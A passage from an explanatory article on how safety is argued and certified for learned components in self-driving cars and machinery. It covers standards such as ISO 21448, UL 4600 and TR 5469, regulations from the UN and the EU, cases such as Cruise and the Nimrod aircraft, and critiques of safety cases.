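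Such a plan combines process evidence with product evidence, because the regulator approves the procedure and every version must still pass its tests. If the manufacturer reuses the same test images for each update, later versions may become tuned to them, which would weaken the evidence. If each version's tumour detection rate may be half a percentage point lower than its predecessor's, ten updates could lower the rate by five points, so the protocol should also compare each version with the one the regulator originally approved.

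The method suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee. It is less useful when an accident reveals an unknown hazard, because the plan is unlikely to include the necessary correction.

### Safety performance indicators

Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as justifying a claim so well that later experience is highly likely to confirm it. Safety performance indicators test whether experience does confirm the claim. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and the developer ties it to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case. Koopman has promoted these indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, includes them.

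The pedestrian budget also shows how such indicators work.

| Assumption in the safety case | Indicator | Expected events in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| A critical encounter occurs once in 1,000 hours | Number of critical encounters | 1,000 |
| The network misses one critical encounter in 1,000 | Misses that another sensor or a later review reveals | 1 |
| Other defences prevent 90% of the resulting collisions | Collisions after a miss | 0.1 |

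If the fleet records 2,000 critical encounters in a million hours, twice the exposure assumed in the safety case, the expected number of collisions also doubles. The developer can discover this long before a collision occurs and then has to revise the safety case, even though an ordinary performance report might show only that the cars had no accidents.

Indicators cannot detect every false assumption. If the network and all the other sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the pedestrian jumps out of the way, the log may contain no record of the near miss. Developers also have to choose what to measure, so an assumption that nobody wrote down will have no indicator.

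### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise's cars were designed to reach a safe state after certain collisions by pulling over, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. California had accepted the cars for driverless commercial service, and two months before the accident it had allowed the company to charge fares throughout the city at any hour. The accident showed that pulling over could itself seriously injure someone.

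In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise traced the failure to its collision-detection software, which had classed the impact as a side collision. As a result, the car tried to leave the lane instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary in such cases. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

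At that rate, a fleet would have to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering the problem at least once. Analysts could have found it sooner by considering, in a hazard analysis, what happens if someone is under the car when it pulls over. An indicator of how often the software misclassified minor collisions might also have given a warning.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 NHTSA imposed a consent order because Cruise's early reports of the crash had left out the dragging.

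## What standards and regulators accept

IEC 61508, the general standard that defines the four SILs, barely mentions AI. Part 3, on software, rates design techniques for each SIL. Its 2010 edition makes no recommendation about using AI to correct faults at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 to 4. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement. This entry covers AI that helps a system recover from its own faults, not a network that carries out the safety function, though engineers often read it as a ban on neural networks. The rest of Part 3 is the greater obstacle, because it was written for software that developers can specify in detail and check part by part against the specification.

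### Sorting AI by its use and its technology

ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report assigns each application a usage level, which describes how the AI can affect safety, and a technology class, which describes how far existing standards can assure the AI.

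| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network detects a person and stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in a safety sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes code for an emergency shutdown |
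| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often a plant needs its emergency shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate camera counts finished products |

TR 5469 applies existing standards to Class I technology because engineers can develop and review it under them. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties that the AI needs and find methods to achieve them, so TR 5469 adds requirements according to the usage level. Nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III, so TR 5469 offers a route for it only at usage level D.

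A pedestrian detector that triggers a brake is clearly at level A1, but its class is debatable. According to TR 5469, a model is easier to assure if it represents a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs. No such relationship connects pixels to pedestrians, and the report lists the lack of a prior specification as a verification problem. A developer would probably claim Class II, citing representative tests, checks for unusual images and guards. A sceptic could argue that these methods do not reduce the risk enough and put the detector in Class III. The classification gives them a common vocabulary but does not settle whether the methods work.

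For AI that existing standards cannot cover, the report divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from data and people, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, methods to achieve them, and acceptance criteria. For the data stage of a pedestrian detector, one property might be that the images cover every kind of work clothing found on the site. The developer has to decide how many images of each kind are enough.

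TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains information rather than requirements, so nobody can comply with it as they can with IEC 61508. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. Part 1, which DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page lists as a project, will set them for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects a system containing AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Part 3 will give examples. According to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version, and a technical specification needs another vote before publication.

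### Three standards for cars

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, deals with hazards from malfunctions. But SMIRK's anomaly check rejected the construction worker even though the network and the computer worked as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as unfamiliar clothing or low sun, that lead the system to behave dangerously. They then improve the system or restrict its use, test the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones by driving and simulation. They aim to make the sets of known and unknown hazardous scenarios small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

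ISO 21448 requires developers to define an acceptance criterion and a validation target, which is the value they use to argue that the system meets the criterion. In the invented pedestrian example, the criterion could be 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, and the target could be a certain number of test encounters without a miss. The standard does not prescribe a number for the criterion, but it describes risk criteria, such as GAMAB and positive risk balance, that could justify the developers' choice.

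ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, manage the data, verify the trained model, analyse its possible errors and monitor it in use. ISO's preview of the draft includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international agreement than a full standard.

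UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case, independent assessment and safety performance indicators, and it lists many topics that the safety case must address. For example, a developer may have to explain how the training data represent unusual road users, or why this does not matter for the product. The developer sets the threshold for acceptable safety.

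Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, describe UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 as the first standards on AI and safety, and write that all three mandate an assurance argument. "Mandate" is too strong for TR 5469, but all three are much closer to Kurd and Kelly's structured argument than to a checklist, although none requires the argument to be white-box or analytical.

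None of the three car standards sets a numerical threshold for a learned component. A universal limit would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others, because the permitted miss rate depends on the vehicle's surroundings and its other defences. However, two developers can follow the same standard and choose limits that differ a hundredfold, so an assessor has to judge how each limit was derived as well as the test results.

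### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems under two international agreements. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and voted unanimously in favour. Under that agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide mutual recognition.

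Neither version took effect immediately. The United Nations (2026) sent the text of draft Regulation No. 185 to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the 1998 agreement, each country has to start its own process of turning the rules into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decline to do so if it gives its reasons in writing.

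The central requirement is that the system be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. A manufacturer has to support this in several ways:

- an audited safety management system that covers development, production and use
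- a safety case for the automated driving system
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, with evidence that the test methods are credible
- monitoring and reporting after release, and recording of safety-relevant data

Credibility matters most for simulators. UN News (2026) confirms that virtual testing tools have to meet strict criteria too.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, carries the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also stresses that the rules set no single performance metric.

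The manufacturer therefore has to define the competent and careful driver. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls this driver a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They could use a reference driver, for example by calculating whether a person with a certain reaction time would have avoided a collision. They could also define behaviour, such as the distance a careful driver keeps from a cyclist. The proposal does not presume that either approach is better.

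This flexibility allows for new technology, but it makes vehicles harder to compare. A manufacturer that assumes a reference driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds sets an easier standard than one that assumes 0.75 seconds. At 50 km/h, the slower driver travels about 10 metres further before braking. An approval authority has to notice such choices and decide whether they are reasonable.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles without AI-specific tests or renewed approval of updated models. GlobalAutoRegs describes the proposal as based on the product's life cycle and existing industry standards. The approach would save authorities much repeated work, but they would rely on the manufacturer's process to catch a bad update.

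*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

### The EU, Britain and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve driverless vehicles for defined areas, fixed routes and automated parking. It defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, competent and careful driving, and the state of the art.

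A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for market entry. It applies to the whole system, and the manufacturer may use another measure. To demonstrate this rate at 95% confidence by driving alone, a developer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would take about four and a half years to complete those hours. The criterion can therefore guide the design, but road testing before approval cannot show that a system meets it.

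The regulation is much more specific about particular situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle has to avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, it has to reduce the speed of impact by at least 20 km/h. When a road user moves into its lane, the vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2.

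Here v is the difference in speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary vehicle, the regulation uses β = 6 metres per second squared, ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds, which gives a limit of 1.41 seconds at a relative speed of 50 km/h. A camera that delivers ten frames a second captures only about one frame in the 0.1 seconds allowed before braking starts, so a network that needs several frames to confirm a detection could fail the requirement even if it does detect the person.

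These are limits on the vehicle's behaviour, and passing them once does not establish a miss rate for the network. If a vehicle passes a test ten times out of ten, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails that test less than 26% of the time. The authority therefore also assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management, checks the credibility of its simulations and requires reports from service. It verifies the safety argument through spot checks, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

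Specific rules can also leave safety-critical details to the manufacturer. After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable standstill that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian along the road while moving to reach such a state.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is an amendment that removes the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, but only for automated valet parking. Cars may drive at up to 30 km/h while parking and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in them, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If an authority accepted too large an object, a car could pass even though it could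 not detect a toddler. The original regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks, which gives the authority grounds to reject such an object.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's approach never resolves the uncertainty before approval. Authorities limit where vehicles can drive, test how the whole system behaves, and leave the rest to monitoring after release. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. The criticism is fair for rare failures, since no feasible amount of prior testing could find them all. Approval is still useful, because tests can find frequent failures before release.

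Britain and China use benchmarks similar to the UN's.

| Rules | Benchmark | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A competent and careful human driver | Objection period runs until the end of January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A manually driven vehicle in comparable services | In force since September 2022 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Careful and competent human drivers | Law since May 2024; the government had planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
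| China's mandatory standard | A qualified and attentive human driver | Approved; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

The British Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for that level of safety and for better road safety in Great Britain overall. It combines a standard for the individual vehicle with a positive risk balance. China's standard covers vehicles that may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and vehicles that drive themselves in designated areas (Level 4). According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), a Level 3 vehicle must monitor whether the driver can resume control and bring itself to the safest possible state if the driver does not respond.

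A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one. Suppose that drunk or distracted people do 2% of the driving and cause a third of the deaths. The death rate of everyone else is then 32% below the average. A vehicle 10% safer than the average driver would have a positive risk balance but would be less safe than the careful driver. Crash records do not always show whether a driver was careful, so a manufacturer that uses this benchmark has to estimate how much safer careful drivers are than average.

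### Certifying a driverless tractor

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Under the old directive, manufacturers could often declare their machines compliant themselves. Locherer and colleagues explain that a safety component based on machine learning will need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's complete quality system, or each individual unit.

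The rule refers to "self-evolving behaviour" that relies on machine learning, but Locherer and colleagues point out that the regulation does not define the term. A network that stays fixed in service does not evolve in the ordinary sense, although it learned its behaviour in training. Locherer and colleagues nevertheless treat safety components that use machine learning as covered. They also warn of a possible shortage of notified bodies and a lack of agreed methods for assessing such components.

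The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified a driverless tractor under the new regulation before the rules became compulsory. The tractor tows goods around ports and logistics yards, and the British company Oxa supplies its self-driving system. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD describes the tractor as the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

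This is an important precedent because an independent assessor has accepted a learned component to detect obstacles instead of requiring a conventional one. A port yard suits such a safety case better than a public road because the operator can control who enters and stopping is usually safe.

Browning's account gives no miss rate, integrity level, number of tests or safety case. Without these details, outsiders know which functions TÜV SÜD examined but cannot tell which evidence persuaded it, or whether the argument depends mainly on the network's test results, a conventional guard or restrictions on the yard. Readers of SMIRK's complete safety case can check such things.

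### Dates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes many safety components as high-risk. Their developers have to manage risks, control the quality of data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Locherer and colleagues note that an assessor can demand access to the data and the model, and further evidence if the documentation is insufficient. This access could give assessors what they need for white-box analysis, although the Act does not require them to prove anything about the network.

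An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for AI in safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new date for safety components used to run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic control and the supply of water or electricity, is 2 December 2027.

These duties largely do not apply to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. When the EU adopts new rules under those laws, it has to adapt the laws to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Regulation 2022/1426 therefore does not come directly under the AI Act in 2028.

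### The approval of Tesla's driver assistance

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving system for use in the Netherlands and began promoting it across the EU. Despite its name, the system requires the driver to pay constant attention. Such systems come under UN Regulation No. 171. The version on EUR-Lex classes them as partial automation and sets minimum safety requirements. The benchmark for fully automated vehicles does not apply to them.

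RDW will not publish its reasons for considering Tesla's Full Self-Driving safe or explain how it evaluated the system. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW regards the details as Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential.

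| Evidence | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Tesla's American safety statistics | Reuters reported that they were inflated; RDW replied that it had not relied on them |
| RDW's own tests | They took place on closed tracks and public roads in various conditions |
| Measures and pass marks | RDW has not specified how it measured performance or safety |

RDW's testing is potentially stronger evidence than the company's statistics, because the authority chose the tests and doesn't sell cars. But without knowing the distance driven, the number of interventions and the pass marks, nobody else can calculate what level of safety the results support. Even 100,000 miles without an injury would be far short of the 3.9 million miles in RAND's calculation.

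The evidence also has to cover the driver, who acts as the guard in this system. If the software fails once in 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99% of the failures, an uncorrected failure occurs once in a million miles. If more reliable software fails once in 100,000 miles but makes drivers so inattentive that they correct only 80% of the failures, an uncorrected failure occurs once in 500,000 miles. Tests by professional drivers who expect a failure would probably overstate how often ordinary owners step in.

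Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its software and detailed designs. European experts in vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much on those grounds. The authority could disclose its acceptance criteria, the distance driven and the number of interventions without revealing how the network works.

The secrecy matters beyond the Netherlands. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that a committee in Brussels, meeting in private, could rely on one national approval to allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads throughout the EU.

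## Evidence about safety arguments themselves

UL 4600 and the new UN rules both require a safety case. This requirement is useful only if writing and reviewing safety cases helps people reach sound decisions. The argument in a safety case can be wrong even when every test result in it is correct.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Engineers had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for years.

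BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The safety case did list the hazard, as H73. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems handed over its work with 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both open and unclassified. The company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team later wrongly rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

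Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the refuelling equipment was newer, and the air force had used the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. Part of the service record therefore came from a different configuration and operational profile.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech by Haddon-Cave, who was by then a judge, lists twelve common faults of military safety cases. Among these faults, consultants wrote at great length without consulting the crews, auditors checked the process instead of the substance, and writers argued that an aircraft was safe without examining why it might not be. Haddon-Cave also warned that Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the top goal states the desired conclusion. The top goal in Kurd and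 Kelly's 2003 diagram does this too. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Kelly similarly warned that complex diagrams can dazzle people and that the number of boxes does not indicate the quality of an argument.

Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed services to write shorter ones themselves, with help from crews and maintainers, and to call them "risk cases" to make clear that they are meant to manage risk, not to assume safety. In a December 2009 statement, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations.

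### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in safety arguments themselves, not only in poor practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" to mean only an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that people can always produce such an argument, whether or not the system is safe. People who set out to prove safety will focus on the evidence that supports it, which is known as confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of arguments for safety.

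Leveson prefers to look directly for ways a system could become unsafe. Her method, STPA, starts from a model of how the parts of a system control each other. Analysts then work out which control actions would be dangerous and what could cause them. In a comparison on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA identified causes that a conventional fault tree had missed, such as delayed or incorrect feedback. On an American missile defence system, it revealed so many ways a missile could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended.

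These results are good evidence that STPA finds hazards, but not that safety cases are harmful, since a developer can include STPA results in a safety case. Leveson's slides also state that the Nimrod investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. That goes further than Haddon-Cave, who blamed the three organisations, budget cuts and years of reorganisation.

Peter Wilkinson, a former regulator of North Sea oil platforms, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014). She had stated in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and thought that published North Sea data contradicted it. He agreed that confirmation bias is a danger, but thought the remedy was rigorous challenge by a regulator. He also pointed out that prescriptive rules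 rest on a similar assumption, that whoever follows them will be safe.

The Nimrod case shows how much independent review depends on the reviewer. The independent adviser did not read the reports. A reviewer needs the time and competence to find faults, and the authority to stop the system from entering service.

Practitioners disagree about how serious the bias is. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown that producing an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors. The engineer knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that replacing safety cases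 with another form of certification might not remove the bias.

Some advocates have accepted part of the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) requires a good safety case to examine why a system may be unsafe. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although all three work at York, where much of the method originated. The main review they found relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They want researchers to compare safety cases with other ways of spending the same money on safety.

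Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose safety cases halved the rate of serious accidents, and researchers compared two equally large groups of otherwise similar systems, only one of which had safety cases. They would need about 70 serious accidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If systems without safety cases had one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, each group would need about 46,000 years of operation.

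The problem extends beyond safety cases. Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that software engineers have never developed a systematic understanding of the relative merits of their assurance methods.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

Researchers can check the reasoning in a safety case without waiting for accidents. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues selected three of the eight published safety arguments they had found. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed which objections were justified. The column for flaws that both found is calculated from their totals.

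| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common flaw in the first case was evidence that did not support the claim. For example, the authors claimed to have enough evidence that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. A developer would make the same mistake by citing a data specification as evidence that the data represent real pedestrians.

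The airspace argument went from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole, but left out what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller to another. Similarly, a car may fail to brake because of how its detector and tracking program interact, even if each meets its requirements.

The two reviewers often noticed different flaws. In the first case, all four flaws that both found were of the most common kind, and each of the 13 flaws of other kinds was noticed by only one reviewer. Some of the difference arose only because reviewer A stopped marking one inference after its first few appearances.

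The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. If they search independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the total number of flaws is approximately the product of the numbers each found, divided by the number they both found. For the airspace case, this gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws, so about six would remain after both reviews. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only four shared findings.

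The sample is too small to show how common fallacies are. Greenwell and colleagues chose arguments that non-specialists could follow, and both aviation cases were preliminary. A fallacy in a safety argument does not show that the system is unsafe, since the conclusion may be true for other reasons. But a decision-maker who accepts a fallacious argument has less evidence of safety than the argument appears to provide.

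### Scoring confidence in an argument

Several methods try to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. Bayesian networks combine probabilities according to how the claims depend on each other. Dempster–Shafer theory also represents how much the assessor does not know. For example, an assessor might assign 0.7 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, and leave the remaining 0.2 undecided.

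Suppose that a claim about a pedestrian detector follows from three subclaims. The assessor is 95% confident that the test images represent real use, 95% confident that the labels are correct, and 99% confident that the statistical calculation is right. If these doubts are independent, confidence in the claim is at least

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.89.

The arithmetic is simple, but someone still has to justify the 95%.

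NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could also give implausible results. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites their work for the criticism that assurance cases do not capture confidence and uncertainty well.

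A confidence score can rise when a safety argument becomes weaker. In an invented example, an argument for an emergency brake covers ten hazards, and the assessor is 99% confident that each is under control. Multiplying the ten figures gives a score of 90.4%. If the developers delete one hazard because they have not finished analysing it, the score rises to 91.4%.

Averaging the figures has a different defect. If all ten hazards stay in the argument but there is no evidence about one of them, the average is still 89%. An argument like the Nimrod safety case could therefore score highly with a fatal hazard left open.

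### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method requires an argument to be sound before anyone calculates a probability for it. The reasoning steps should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true, whereas an inductive step only makes the claim more likely.

The argument "the detector found 97% of pedestrians in tests, so it will find at least 93% on the road" is inductive. Engineers can make it deductive by adding subclaims that the tests represent road conditions and that the sample is large enough for the margin of error. Reviewers can then see and challenge these assumptions, though the conclusion is no more certain than before.

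A test result never strictly implies a claim about future behaviour, so evidence has to be judged differently from reasoning steps. On an SRI web page, Rushby proposes evaluating reasoning steps by logic and evidence by epistemology, the theory of knowledge. One approach is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A detector with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, compared with 5% for a detector with a pfd of 10⁻³. Passing therefore favours the better detector by a factor of about 15. A completed checklist favours neither detector if good and bad detectors are equally likely to have one.

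A defeater is a reason a claim, or a step in the reasoning, may be false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search for defeaters while they build the argument and to record how they resolved each one. The goal is indefeasibility, which means the developers and reviewers have considered possible objections so thoroughly that no new information would change their decision. Some doubts will remain, and someone has to assess whether the risk from them is acceptable.

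For example, the claim that SMIRK misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres rests on an independent test in which it missed 3.2%.

| Possible defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the test images are wrong | The simulator sets each pedestrian's position | Largely resolved |
| Real camera images differ from simulated ones | Limit the claim to the simulator | Resolved by a narrower claim |
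| The system misses some kinds of pedestrian much more often | Set and test a separate limit for each kind | Open |
| After one false rejection, the system ignores the person for the rest of the encounter | Test complete encounters as well as single images | Open for the claim that the car brakes in time |

The last defeater is an objection to inferring the car's safety from the 7% claim. It doesn't undermine the claim itself, which concerns single images, so a developer who looked for objections only to the test result could easily miss it.

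Indefeasibility is a realistic aim in SMIRK's simulator, where nothing appears unless a script puts it there. On a public road, a new kind of clothing or vehicle could always change an assessor's mind. The developer therefore has to limit where the car drives or present separate evidence that such surprises are rare enough to accept.

Listing defeaters also achieves little if nobody has to act on them. BAE Systems listed the Nimrod's fatal hazard but left it open. To prevent a repeat, the release procedure has to stop a system from entering service while a serious defeater remains unresolved.

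### What limits confidence in a learned component

Leveson observes that software-related accidents usually result from flawed requirements. Rushby gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the software involved in the two crashes did what its requirements specified, as far as is known. Flawed requirements matter even more for a learned component, because nobody can write complete requirements for it.

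*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how a weakness in a network leads to harm. Unsuitable training data or a poor architecture leaves the network with an insufficiency. A particular input, the triggering condition, then produces a wrong output. If later checks do not correct it, the system acts dangerously. A safety case can present evidence about each step, including the data, the network's known weaknesses and the checks that catch its errors.

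Burton also expresses the contract for a learned component as a probability. If A stands for the contract's assumptions, such as daylight and a clean lens, and G for the performance it guarantees, the condition for acceptable safety is

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the required probability of success. Like a pfd, the left-hand side depends on the operational profile, which engineers can never know exactly for a road.

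The condition covers only situations in which the assumptions hold. Suppose that the detector fails in one encounter in 1,000 when they hold and in one in ten when they do not. If the assumptions hold in 95% of encounters, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006,

which is six times the rate in the safety case. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the system recognises when the assumptions no longer hold.

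A later paper, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), examines three sources of doubt in the safety argument. The specification or other context may be wrong; SMIRK's requirements, for instance, do not cover people lying on the road. The evidence may be unreliable, perhaps because labels are missing. The inference may fail, as when engineers calculate a failure rate per encounter by treating successive frames as independent.

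The paper also uses a scale of uncertainty from economics. The table applies it to a pedestrian detector.

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example | Effect of more tests of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | Sensor noise sometimes hides a pedestrian | They measure the effect but do not remove it |
| 2 | Limited confidence in a probability | 300 successful encounters support a pfd of only 10⁻² | They reduce the uncertainty |
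| 3 | Incomplete evidence | The tests include no wheelchair users | None |
| 4 | Unknown structure | Nobody knows which features of a person affect detection | Little or none |

A confidence interval covers only the first two levels, so it can be very narrow even if the tests include no wheelchair users. According to the paper, reliable numbers are impossible at level 4, so assessors have to rely largely on qualitative judgement. The paper recommends combining both kinds of evidence and continuing to revise the argument after release. In 2023 the industry had not agreed on which set of methods would be sufficient.

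### Language models as authors and reviewers

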